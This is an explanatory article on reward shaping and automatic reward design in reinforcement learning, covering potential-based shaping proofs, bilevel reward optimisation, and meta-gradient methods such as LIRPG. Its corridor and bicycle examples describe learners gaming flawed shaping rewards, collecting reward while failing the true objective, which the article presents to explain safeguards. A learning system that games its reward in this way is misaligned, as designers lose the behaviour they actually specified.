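# Automatically designed shaping rewards: bilevel learning and reward code written by language models

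## Sparse objectives, shaping rewards and the problem of designing them

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward, which somebody has to write. For many tasks, the only reward an engineer can write with confidence records success alone, such as 1 if the robot has opened the door and 0 otherwise. A learner that starts from random behaviour may need a great many attempts to earn its first 1. Engineers therefore add rewards for signs of progress, which is called reward shaping. Doing this by hand takes skill and many retries, and the results can go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. Automatic reward design uses an optimiser instead or, more recently, a language model that writes the reward as a computer program.

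### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the learner observes a state s, takes an action a, moves to a new state s' and receives a reward r(s, a, s'). The probabilities of the possible new states depend only on s and a, not on anything earlier. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given the state.

The learner tries to maximise its discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

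Many systems learn by policy gradient. They run a policy, then adjust its parameters to make actions that came before a high return more likely. If every return in the sample is zero, the estimated adjustment is zero and the policy does not change.

A sparse reward is zero at nearly every step, so a learner that starts by acting at random can take a long time to find any reward. In a corridor with the start against a wall at one end and the goal at the other, a learner that steps forward or back with equal probability takes 12 steps on average to reach a goal three steps away, and 10,100 to reach one a hundred steps away. Random behaviour does much worse in tasks where a single mistake means failure. If success requires twenty correct yes-or-no choices in a row, it succeeds about once in a million attempts.

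A shaping reward is an extra reward that the designer adds to the original reward during training only. The learner trains on the sum of the two, but the designer still judges it on the original, which expresses the true objective. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) asks when a solution to the shaped task still solves the original task, and when the shaped task is easier to learn. Theorists have a good answer to the first question but rather little on the second.

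### A bonus that changes the goal

In the earlier three-step corridor, the reward for reaching the goal is 1 and γ = 0.9. Walking straight there earns this reward on the third step, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81, while wandering forever gives a return of 0. An obvious shaping reward is 0.5 for every step forward and nothing for a step back. The shaped return (the total with the shaping reward counted) of walking straight to the goal is then 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + 0.81, or about 2.17. A learner that alternates forever between stepping forward and stepping back gets 0.5 on every second step, for a shaped return of 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.63, which is higher even though it never reaches the goal.

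The best policy under this reward walks to the last cell before the goal and then moves back and forth, earning about 2.87. From that cell, turning back is worth 2.37, while entering the goal is worth 1.5. A more competent learner is therefore more likely to fail the task. Researchers use the terms specification gaming and reward hacking for cases where a learner collects high reward as written but fails the true objective.

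A smaller bonus would help. If b is the bonus, stepping into the goal from the last cell yields 1 + b and turning back yields γb/(1 − γ²), so entering the goal gives the higher return again once b falls below about 0.27. But that threshold depends on the rest of the problem, and at γ = 0.99 it drops to about 0.02. Calculating it by hand is impractical in a task with thousands of states.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, set a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded driving towards the goal but did not punish driving away from it, and the learner ended up circling its starting point in loops 20 to 50 metres in radius. It earned reward on the half of each circle that headed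 roughly towards the goal and was not punished on the other half.

### Potential-based shaping

The natural repair is to charge for a step back what a step forward paid. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, made this exact. Give every state a score Φ(s), the potential, and pay the learner the discounted change in the score:

shaping reward = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

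They proved that adding a reward of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property called policy invariance. This holds even if Φ is a poor measure of progress, although a poor Φ may slow learning.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the learner passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards along the way is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

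The term γΦ(s₁) turns up once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so does every other term in the middle. They cancel in pairs (mathematicians say that the sum telescopes) and only the two ends survive:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends in a terminal state with potential zero, the first of these terms vanishes. If the episode never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and takes the term with it, provided Φ is bounded. Either way the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever route the learner took. Since this is true of every route, it is true of the average over random routes as well, and so for any policy

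shaped return from s₀ = true return from s₀ − Φ(s₀)

The returns of all policies that start in the same state shift by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Klassen points out that this also applies to near-optimal policies, so a policy whose return is 0.1 below the best in the shaped task is also 0.1 below the best in the original.

In the corridor example, let Φ be −0.5 times the distance to the goal, so it is −1.5 at the start, then −1, −0.5, and 0 at the goal. The three forward steps now give shaping rewards of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5, with a discounted sum of 1.5. Stepping forward from the start and then back gives 0.6 and then −0.35, and repeating this forever also gives a discounted sum of exactly 1.5.

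| Policy | Goal reward only | With 0.5 per forward step | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.81 | 2.17 | 2.31 |
| Forward and back at the start, forever | 0 | 2.63 | 1.5 |
| Up to the last cell, then back and forth forever | 0 | 2.87 | 1.5 |

The gap between arriving and not arriving is 0.81 in the last column, as in the first. The loop does receive shaping reward, although people sometimes explain the theorem by claiming that a cycle of states earns none. Bahrpeyma corrects them, explaining that single transitions in a cycle can yield a large shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total shaping reward by looping, because every policy from that start receives the same total.

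### What the theorem assumes

The potential must depend only on the state and stay fixed during training (potentials that change need an amended formula). The shaping reward must be added to the true reward. Bahrpeyma stresses that if a designer replaces the true reward with a substitute, the theorem guarantees nothing unless someone separately proves a link between the two. Klassen lists further conditions for the undiscounted case (γ = 1): there is an absorbing state, which the learner cannot leave and which yields no more reward, every policy reaches it with probability 1, and its potential is zero.

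The condition on terminal states is the one a designer can break without noticing, because a formula for Φ will usually produce some number for a terminal state whether or not it should. Suppose a trapdoor beside the start of the corridor ends the episode with no reward, and Φ gives it a score of 2. Stepping into it at once then gives a return of 0.9 × 2 + 1.5 = 3.3, while walking to the goal still gives 2.31, so the optimal policy is to jump down the trapdoor. If the trapdoor's potential is set to zero, jumping gives 1.5, as does every other way of failing.

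Some researchers deliberately drop the condition that the potential is zero at the end of an episode. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers tasks that give reward only on entering a goal state, and notes that under this condition all finite episodes that miss the goal have the same return. A policy-gradient method that scores each episode by its total therefore cannot distinguish an episode that nearly reached the goal from one that came nowhere near it, even with the shaping reward. The shaping can only help methods that estimate values step by step. The paper instead lets terminal states keep non-zero potentials, accepting a possibly different optimal policy in exchange for faster learning.

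### The necessity half

Ng and colleagues also proved a limited converse. They write in their abstract that transformations other than potential-based shaping and rescaling all rewards by a positive factor "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the task. An appendix to *Robusta* (2021) states more precisely that if a shaping reward is not potential-based, there exist some transition probabilities and some true reward for which no policy that is optimal with shaping is optimal without it.

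That claim is only that a bad case exists, so a shaping reward of another form does not necessarily spoil the task at hand. A bonus of 0.1 per forward step is not potential-based, but it does no harm in the three-step corridor because it is below the threshold of 0.27. The designer does have to check that such a reward is safe for the particular task, whereas the guarantee for a potential holds without any knowledge of how the world works.

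*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potential shaping remains the only safe additive change even when the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about the transition dynamics. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) identifies all the transformations that preserve the optimal policies of one given task.

### What a potential can contribute

None of this makes learning faster by itself. According to Klassen's summary, Ng and colleagues suggest making Φ approximate the optimal value function, which assigns to each state the return that an optimal policy would get from it. In the corridor those values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, with 0 at the goal. With these values as Φ, every correct step gives a total reward of 0, while a step back gives −0.17 from the second cell and −0.19 from the third. A learner that considered only the next reward would walk straight to the goal. Anyone who has the optimal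 value function has already solved the task, so in practice designers use a rough guess. For a grid world in which moves succeed 80 per cent of the time, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated return for each action in each state. Wiewiora showed in 2003, in a result that Bahrpeyma reviews, that potential-based shaping has the same effect on this kind of learning as starting the table at Φ(s) instead of zero and using the original reward. Shaping is therefore a modest intervention, because the potential only supplies initial estimates, which experience overwrites. The equivalence holds for tables and the standard ways of choosing actions from them, but it may not hold for large neural networks.

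### The reward design problem

So the theorem protects the optimum and leaves the choice of reward open. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned that choice into an optimisation problem of its own. Their interest was in psychology, specifically in why evolution would give animals a taste for play and exploration, but the formulation serves engineers just as well. It has four ingredients:

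- a world, or a range of worlds with some probability for each;
- a space of candidate rewards R;
- a learning algorithm A, with its limits included;
- a task metric F, which scores the outcome on the true objective. Singh and colleagues call it the fitness function.

The problem is to find the candidate that gives the highest score on F once the learner has trained on it:

outer level: choose r in R to maximise the expected value of F(π_r)

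inner level: π_r = the policy that A produces when it trains on r

Mathematicians call a nested problem like this bilevel optimisation. Each trial value at the outer level requires a whole training run at the inner level, and nearly all the engineering in the field is a response to the amount of computation this takes.

Versions differ in what F evaluates. Singh and colleagues apply F to the learner's entire history, including its early mistakes, so a reward scores better if it leads to the same behavior faster. An engineer who can train in simulation and discard the failures will more often score only the final policy, as in the formula above.

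F appears only at the outer level, and the formula doesn't require r to resemble F or to satisfy policy invariance. A reward whose optimal policy is absurd still counts as good if this learner, in the time it has, ends up doing well on F. Singh, Lewis and colleagues note in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that if R contains the reward that simply gives the learner F, the best reward in R can never do worse than that one. This follows from the definition. It doesn't guarantee that a search will find the best reward, and it leaves open the substantive question of whether anything in R does strictly better.

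### Why a limited learner may need a different reward

Even when a designer wants an agent to maximize F, it can help to train the agent on a different reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto argue that real learners have limited time, memory and foresight, and that a different reward can compensate for these limits.

Their clearest experiment puts an agent in a six-by-six grid of four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. These corners vary from one world to the next. The agent's score, F, rises by one for each step on which it is not hungry, and eating relieves hunger for one step. Drinking doesn't raise F, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step. The agent learns by Q-learning over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations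 of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The best reward function gave 1.0 when the agent was fed and thirsty, 0.5 when it was fed and not thirsty, −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty. So it penalized thirst by 0.04 when the agent was hungry, although F does not depend on thirst. Every reward function that beat the best one based on eating alone had such a penalty, and its size mattered a good deal. When the penalty was too large, agents kept themselves well watered but did not eat often enough.

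In principle, the reward for eating is enough here, because drinking leads to eating and Q-learning with unlimited experience would propagate the value of food back along the whole path to the water. The penalty saves the agent from having to learn this slowly in every new world. But small negative rewards also encourage exploration, by making untried actions look better than tried ones. Singh and colleagues suspect that the lack of this effect is why a reward of zero for everything except eating did very badly. The fair comparison is therefore with the best reward that could set two values freely, one for being fed and one for everything else. That reward could use the same effect, and it still did worse than the reward with the penalty.

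In a second experiment, food is inside boxes, and the agent must open a box and eat on the very next step. In one condition there is no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life, so F gives it nothing to learn from during that time. The best of some 54,000 rewards gave a slightly smaller penalty for a half-open box than for a closed one (−0.01 against −0.05 for a hungry agent). Agents trained on it had learned where the boxes were and how to open them by the time the food appeared, whereas agents with the best food-based reward could only start learning then.

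Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, then varied the agent's limits. Their agent forages for worms in three dead-end corridors. It learns a model of the world and uses it to plan d steps ahead, and it never needs to plan more than 8 steps ahead in this world. The designer's reward is 1 per worm. The alternative rewards add a bonus for actions that the agent has not taken recently in its current location. At depth 0 the agent acts at random, so the choice of reward makes no difference. At depth 8 and beyond, the plain worm reward is optimal. At depths in between, the bonus helped greatly, and at some of them it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

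In another version the agent can plan as far as it likes but cannot see a worm until it stands on the same spot, and it has no memory of where it has already looked. The results, in worms per step:

| Agent | Worms per step |
|---|---|
| Worm reward only | 0.0000086 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 |
| Agent that tracks where worms could be | 0.1153 |

An agent trained on the designer's exact objective did far worse than one that acted at random. The best reward put a weight of 0.989 on the bonus for neglected actions and 0.147 on the worms. That bonus depends on how long ago the agent last took an action, so it is not a potential over states, and it never fades. Sorg and colleagues observe that work on shaping, including Ng and colleagues', mostly aims at fast convergence to a fixed behaviour, whereas this forager does best if it never stops exploring.

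Because the experimenters had built these small worlds to expose one limit at a time, they also tested Acrobot, a standard problem in which a two-link arm must swing its tip above a line. Rewarding the height of the tip improved learning at every resolution of the learner's approximation except the coarsest.

The effect of a bonus in the corridor also depends on the learner, and a bonus that helps one planner can trap another that looks further ahead. With the sparse reward, a planner that looks only one or two steps ahead has no reason to leave the start. With the faulty bonus of 0.5 per forward step, which made endless pacing optimal, it walks straight to the goal because it does not look far enough ahead to find the loop. A planner that looks three steps ahead can find the goal from the start without a bonus. With the bonus, its best three-step plan from the last cell before the goal is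 to go back, come forward again and then step in. It makes the same plan each time it returns to that cell, so it keeps turning back and never reaches the goal.

So the same reward that helps the weak learner makes the stronger one fail. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the benefit of a separate reward disappears along with the learner's limits. The corridor suggests that a reward chosen for a weak learner may even have to be removed when the learner improves. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. With Φ set to −0.5 times the distance, the short-sighted and far-sighted planners both reach the goal. But shaping of this kind can only change how an agent learns, and the foraging agent without a memory needed a different objective.

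In these experiments, rewards carried over better when the world changed and the learner stayed the same. Sorg and colleagues gave an agent a flawed model of its surroundings and optimised its reward separately in two worlds, one with a dark room where its location sensor failed and one with a fan that blew it off course. In both, the best reward penalised places where the model predicted badly. In the dark-room world, the reward optimised for the windy world scored 0.0896, compared with 0.0895 for the reward optimised there and 0.0138 for the plain worm reward. They call this a small and preliminary illustration, which is fair because it covers only two worlds of much the same shape.

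### Two ways to solve the outer problem

All these results show that a better reward exists, which *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, calls weak mitigation of the learner's limits. They do not address how much experience it takes to find that reward, which Singh, Lewis and Barto did not try to reduce. In the delayed-food version of the box experiment, testing 54,000 rewards in 200 worlds for 20,000 steps each took 216 billion steps of experience for a single setting of the learning rate and exploration rate, and they tried several settings.

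They used a search, which repeatedly proposed a reward, trained on it and measured F. In a search, the reward can be a table of numbers, a formula or a program, and the training run only has to produce a score at the end. But a blind search scales poorly. A reward with ten adjustable numbers and ten possible values for each has ten billion variants, so the search depends on good proposals. Systems such as Eureka use a language model to write candidate rewards as code and revise them based on the results.

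Differentiation uses the inside of the training run. Let φ stand for the parameters of the reward and θ for those of the policy. Training on the reward produces θ, and θ determines the score, so the chain rule of calculus gives

dF/dφ = dF/dθ · dθ/dφ

Policy-gradient methods already estimate the first factor, the effect of a small change in the policy on the score. The second factor, the effect of a small change in the reward on the trained policy, can be computed in principle because the reward enters each update of θ through ordinary arithmetic. An early example is Dabney and Barto's *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (2010), which computed the gradient of an agent's fitness with respect to its reward function from a trajectory of experience, using a procedure similar to the one that trains recurrent neural networks, and updated the reward after each pass. One derivative adjusts all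 the reward's parameters at once, however many there are, so the reward can be a neural network. However, the reward must vary smoothly with its parameters, the learning algorithm must be differentiable, and the chain of derivatives grows with every update it passes through.

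## Learning an intrinsic reward by differentiating through the policy update

In the chain rule, dθ/dφ, the effect of the reward on the trained policy, is hard to compute because the reward enters thousands of updates. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) avoided the problem by using agents that plan their actions and have no trained policy. In 2018, a method for policy-gradient learners calculated the reward's effect through a single update and ignored its effect through the others.

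### Policy gradient for reward design

At every step, the planning agent uses its model of the world to compute the total reward Q(a) it expects over the next d steps after each action a. It then picks a with probability proportional to exp(τQ(a)), so a large τ makes it nearly always pick the action with the highest Q(a). The planner's reward is a weighted sum of features, and policy gradient for reward design (PGRD) adjusts only the weights. Changing a weight changes Q(a) and therefore the action probabilities, so the weights are in effect the parameters of a policy. Standard policy-gradient methods can tune them to raise the designer's return.

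What remains is the derivative of the planned values with respect to the weights. Sorg and colleagues adapt an earlier result by Neu and Szepesvári, which gives this derivative the same recursive form as planning itself:

derivative of Q_d(s, a) = derivative of R(s, a) + γ × expected derivative of Q_{d−1}(s', b)

Here b is the best action in the next state s'. The planner can compute the values and their derivatives together. At d = 0 the agent scores each action by its immediate reward, and PGRD becomes an existing policy-gradient method. For a fixed model and suitably shrinking step sizes, the weights provably converge, typically to a local optimum of the designer's return.

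The experiments with PGRD again used a worm-foraging world. As before, an agent that could plan all the way to the food, which was at most six steps away, gained nothing from a different reward. Among agents that planned less far ahead, those that adjusted their reward over 5,000 steps did significantly better than those that kept the designer's reward. Agents of every planning depth approached the best possible rate when the reward had a separate value for each pair of observation and action. When the reward was instead built from a few features, mainly how recently the agent had been in a place or acted there, agents that planned three to five steps ahead reached that rate sooner, but shallower planners never reached it.

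In another test, the agents' model wrongly left out the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, and deeper planning slowed it further, but the agents eventually reached the best rate. In principle, a full table of rewards can cancel any error in the model, because some table always makes the planner's values match scores that would produce good behaviour.

### The two updates

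In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) differentiate the learning step, because an agent that learns its policy has no planner to differentiate. Their method, LIRPG, uses one neural network for the policy π_θ and another, with parameters η, that assigns an intrinsic reward r^in(s, a) to each state and action. The learning system produces this intrinsic reward for itself, while the reward r^ex comes from the environment.

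The policy takes a gradient step on the sum of the two rewards:

θ' = θ + α ∇_θ J^{ex+in}(θ)

J^{ex+in} is the expected discounted return when each step pays r^ex + λ r^in, α is a step size, and λ sets the weight of the intrinsic part. The reward network then takes a gradient step on the environment reward alone, as the updated policy would earn it:

η' = η + β ∇_η J^ex(θ')

The intrinsic reward is no part of J^ex, so η can affect it only by way of θ'. By the chain rule, the derivative is

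∇_η J^ex(θ') = ∇_θ' J^ex(θ') · ∇_η θ'

This product is the meta-gradient. Its first factor is an ordinary policy gradient. The second comes from the arithmetic of the policy update. For a step t of a recorded trajectory, that update adds α G ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) to θ, where G is the discounted sum of both rewards from step t onwards. Only the intrinsic part of G depends on η, so

∇_η θ' = αλ [Σ_{i≥t} γ^{i−t} ∇_η r^in(s_i, a_i)] ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t)

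Raising the intrinsic reward that follows a_t makes the policy more likely to choose a_t next time. If choosing a_t more often would increase the environment reward, the update to η raises that intrinsic reward.

The formula treats θ as a constant, although earlier versions of the intrinsic reward helped to produce it. The derivative therefore passes through only one update, which keeps the amount of computation small but leaves out any effect of the reward beyond that update.

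Each round of the algorithm has five steps:

1. Run π_θ and record a trajectory D of states, actions and environment rewards.
2. Compute the intrinsic rewards along D, add them to the environment rewards with weight λ, and update θ to θ'.
3. Estimate from D how the environment return changes with θ'.
4. Differentiate the update in step 2 with respect to η, again using D.
5. Multiply the results of steps 3 and 4, update η, and start the next round from θ'.

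Step 3 really calls for a fresh trajectory, because it concerns the new policy and D came from the old one. To avoid a second run, Zheng and colleagues reuse D and estimate the first factor as

G^ex(s_t, a_t) · ∇_θ' π_θ'(a_t|s_t) / π_θ(a_t|s_t)

where G^ex is the environment return from step t. Dividing by the old probability compensates for actions that the old policy chose more often than the new one would. It does not correct the states that the agent visited or the rewards that came later, so the estimate is good only while θ' is close to θ.

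### A bandit with one parameter

A two-armed bandit is a task with one choice between two arms. Suppose the good arm gives a task reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The policy picks the good arm with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5 at θ = 0. It trains only on an intrinsic reward, which is η for the good arm and 0 for the other. Both η and θ start at 0, and both step sizes are 1.

The policy's own objective is ησ(θ). Its derivative is ησ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)), or 0.25η at θ = 0, so the update gives θ' = 0.25η and ∇_η θ' = 0.25. The true return after the update is σ(θ'). Since η starts at 0, θ' is 0, where the derivative of σ(θ') is 0.25. The meta-gradient is therefore 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, and η rises from 0 to 0.0625.

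The policy does not change in this first round, because η was still 0 when the policy was updated. In the second round θ rises to about 0.016. After ten rounds η is about 0.60 and the policy picks the good arm 66 per cent of the time, although it has never been trained on the true reward.

These are exact averages. With sampled pulls, using the same data for both factors biases their product, and dividing by the old probabilities does not remove the bias. Suppose each round uses one pull. If it is the good arm, both factors are 0.5 and their product is 0.25. If it is the other arm, the product is 0. The average is 0.125, twice the correct value, because the same lucky pull raises both factors. With n pulls per round, the excess is only 1/n of the correct value, so it hardly matters in large batches. In this example, the average has the right sign for any batch size.

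### Atari games

The 2018 experiments added LIRPG to standard learners of the time. For Atari video games the learner was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy-gradient method with a second network that predicts returns to reduce noise. Zheng and colleagues chose 15 games on which A2C was known to do well but learned slowly enough to leave room for improvement. They ran each agent five times per game, for 50 million steps. One baseline was A2C with the game score as its only reward. The other also received a live bonus, a constant reward for every step the agent stayed alive.

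LIRPG beat plain A2C on all 15 games, and by more than ten per cent on nine of them, on a scale normalised by human scores. It beat the live bonus on every game except Space Invaders and Asterix. However, the comparison favours LIRPG. Its plotted result for each game is the best of 24 settings (six values of λ combined with four values of another weight), while plain A2C kept its default settings and the live bonus had a single value, chosen on two games. Picking the best of 24 noisy results raises a score somewhat even if the intrinsic reward does nothing.

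To see what the network had learned, they also froze a trained agent, ran it for 100,000 steps, and plotted the average and spread of the intrinsic reward for each action. The reward for most actions varied a good deal during play, so the network had learned more than a fixed preference for certain actions. The plots do not show which features of the screen it responded to. A designer can read a potential such as the distance to the goal and object to it, but would find it hard to judge a convolutional network that turns four video frames into a number for each action.

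Such a reward need not resemble progress. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) proves that a learned reward can correct for a flaw in the learning algorithm. Policy-gradient programs commonly weight states by how often the agent visits them, although the discounted objective gives later visits less weight. For any policy, there is a reward that makes the flawed update equal to the correct one. This reward equals each action's long-run value multiplied by the ratio of the correct state weight to the one in use. The proof shows only that such a reward exists, and a given network may be unable to represent or find it.

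### Delayed rewards in MuJoCo

The experiments on simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Zheng and colleagues made the reward sparser by withholding it for 10, 20 or 40 steps and then giving the agent the accumulated sum. They used five robots and trained each agent for a million steps, with ten random seeds. This comparison is fairer than the one on Atari because LIRPG kept the same settings for all five robots, while the live bonus was set to its best value for each.

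With a delay of 20 steps, LIRPG clearly outperformed PPO on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid, but did worse on Ant. It beat the live bonus on four of the five and roughly matched it on HalfCheetah.

Another version trained the policy on the intrinsic reward alone, as in the bandit. It performed about as well as the mixed reward on three robots, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. A live bonus alone could not have produced these results, since it gives the robot no reason to move forward. The reward network still trained on the environment reward, so the experiment tests whether the policy can learn the task from that network's rewards. It does not test learning without a task reward.

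Unlike potential-based shaping, LIRPG comes with no guarantee that it preserves the optimal policies. Its intrinsic reward can be any function of state and action that the network can represent, and Bahrpeyma lists no theorem that provides such a guarantee. In practice, the outer update pushes against a reward that lowers the environment return, provided that the harm appears in the estimate.

### When the true reward never arrives

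The sparse tasks that motivate reward shaping are much harder for this method than tasks where the reward is delayed but still arrives every 20 steps. The environment return G^ex multiplies the whole outer estimate, so if no trajectory contains a success, G^ex is zero everywhere and the meta-gradient is zero too. The untrained intrinsic reward still changes the policy, but in directions unrelated to the task.

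When successes are merely rare, the meta-gradient shrinks faster than the ordinary gradient. In the bandit, suppose the policy picks the good arm once in a hundred pulls. Training directly on the true reward gives a gradient of 0.0099, about 25 times smaller than at even odds. The meta-gradient is the square of that number, about 0.0001, which is about 640 times smaller than at even odds. It is squared because the same small factor appears in both the effect of η on the policy and the effect of the policy on the return. More than a third of all batches of 100 pulls would contain no success and so give no signal.

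A one-step meta-gradient can amplify a weak signal from the task, but it cannot lead the agent to its first success. A hand-written potential can help the agent get there because its author already knows roughly where the goal lies. With a learned reward, that knowledge must come from somewhere else, such as earlier tasks of the same kind.

### Short-horizon bias

The other weakness is that the method scores the policy after only one update. A change to the reward that would improve the policy after a thousand updates gets no credit if it has no effect on the next one, and it counts as harmful if it makes the policy worse at first.

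Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, named and analysed this effect for a different quantity, the learning rate of a neural network. The error can be pictured as a long valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor, where noisy gradients throw the learner from side to side. Lowering the learning rate dampens this bouncing and reduces the error at once, but it also slows movement along the floor, where most of the remaining improvement lies. An optimiser that minimises the error one step ahead therefore lowers the rate much too soon. In the experiments on real networks, even a horizon of 100 steps led to learning rates several orders of magnitude too small.

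How much the same bias harms a learned reward is a separate empirical question. Exploration seems most likely to suffer, because trying something unfamiliar usually lowers reward at first and raises it only later, if at all.

Differentiating through N updates normally requires storing the intermediate results of all N, so memory use grows with N. The derivative also becomes a longer product of noisy factors. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, treat full differentiation through a long training run as infeasible and study the compromises. Differentiating through only part of the run introduces bias, and accounting for how η changes the data the learner later collects can add variance. They also find that estimating second derivatives, which several popular methods do, always adds bias and can add variance.

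### Rewards for a whole lifetime

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) criticise LIRPG as myopic and make the outer objective the lifetime return, which is the total discounted environment reward over all the episodes in a lifetime. Each lifetime begins with a randomly initialised policy and a task drawn from a distribution, and it lasts for many episodes. Only the reward network carries over to the next lifetime.

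The reward network is recurrent, so it has a memory, and its input is the agent's whole history in that lifetime, including past rewards and the ends of episodes. It can therefore reward the agent for entering a room on the first visit and stop once the room has turned out to be empty, which a fixed function of the current state cannot do.

The policy trains on the intrinsic reward alone. A lifetime can involve thousands of updates, but the meta-gradient passes through only five of them, so another network, the lifetime value function, learns to predict from the history how much environment reward the rest of the lifetime will bring. The outer update adds this prediction to the observed rewards. The intrinsic reward can then get credit for a benefit many episodes away, if the value network can predict it.

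Zheng and colleagues used four small grid worlds, with results averaged over 30 seeds:

| World | Task | Episodes per lifetime | New agents with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Find an invisible goal, which stays put for the lifetime | 200 | Searched unvisited cells, then kept returning to the goal |
| Random ABC | Choose among three objects whose values change between lifetimes | 50 | Tried A and C, avoided B, then kept to the better one |
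| Key-Box | The same choice, but the objects are boxes that need a key | 5,000 | Explored almost optimally |
| Non-stationary ABC | A and C swap values every 250 episodes | 1,000 | Recovered quickly after each swap |

In Empty Rooms, these agents learned faster than agents trained on the environment reward, with or without a bonus for rarely visited states. The bonus helped agents find the goal but kept drawing them away from it afterwards. In Key-Box, agents trained on the environment reward never learned to open a box. In the last world, the learned reward turned negative for the agent's current favourite a few episodes before the swap. This made the policy more random, so the agent adapted faster when the values changed.

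The baselines started from scratch, while the learned reward had already been trained at length. By the published settings, training it for Empty Rooms took 200,000 outer updates with 64 lifetimes in parallel, or roughly half a billion steps of experience. A new agent's whole lifetime there lasts at most 20,000 steps. Because agents had found goals in many other lifetimes during training, the learned reward could also guide an agent that had not yet found one.

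RL² and MAML are better comparisons because they also learn across tasks. RL² trains a recurrent policy over whole lifetimes, and MAML trains a starting policy that adapts after a few updates. The learned reward did better than MAML. RL² did better than the learned reward, largely because its policy can already move around the grid on the first step, whereas an agent trained with the learned reward starts with a random policy and has to learn everything. Those agents still ended up performing about as well as RL².

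The learned reward's advantage appeared when the agent changed. In Random ABC, the same reward could train agents whose left/right and up/down controls were reversed, as well as agents with four extra diagonal moves. It also worked for Q-learning agents, although it had been learned with a policy-gradient method. RL² and MAML did poorly with the reversed controls because the policies they transfer are tied to the original controls. The reward transfers because it depends on how the agent's state changes, regardless of which action caused the change. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single five-by-five room.

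One experiment tested short-horizon bias directly by replacing the lifetime return with the return of the current episode. Performance dropped in every world except Empty Rooms. Random ABC shows why. The value of object A is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and that of C from 0 to 0.5. In a single episode C is the better choice, with an average of 0.25 against 0 for A. An agent that tries both and then keeps to the better one averages about 0.40 per episode after the trials. Over 50 episodes it collects about 19, against 12.5 for an agent that always takes C. This gain depends on a first visit to A, which an episodic objective penalises.

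### Other ways to get the outer signal

Later researchers tried to avoid differentiating through the learner. In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024) treat the policy updates as a black box and train the intrinsic reward with reinforcement learning too, so the inner learner need not be differentiable. They report that the learned rewards worked well compared with training on the environment reward, on families of continuous-control tasks where the evaluated agents received only sparse rewards.

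Bahrpeyma describes a related 2024 design by Ma and colleagues, in which a second agent observes the policy's trajectories and gives it a dense reward. This reward agent also learns by reinforcement learning, with the policy's environment return as its objective. The experiments showed faster and more stable learning on sparse continuous-control tasks, but there is no proof that the two agents converge when they learn together. Bahrpeyma adds that any outer level that compares the results of separate training runs must also distinguish the effect of the reward from that of the random seed.

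Theoretical work such as *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) evaluates a reward at the policy that is optimal for it, as if the inner training had run to completion instead of stopping after one update. The inner objective includes a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the choice of actions. In the bandit with an entropy bonus of weight 1, the optimal θ for a given η is η, so the true return is σ(η) and its derivative at η = 0 is 0.25. This is four times the one-step value, and it stays at 0.25 even if the learner currently picks the good arm only once in a hundred pulls.

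Without the entropy bonus, this derivative would not exist, because every policy would be optimal at η = 0, while any positive η would make it optimal to choose the good arm every time. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when a problem has several optimal policies, the formulation may also need a rule for selecting one.

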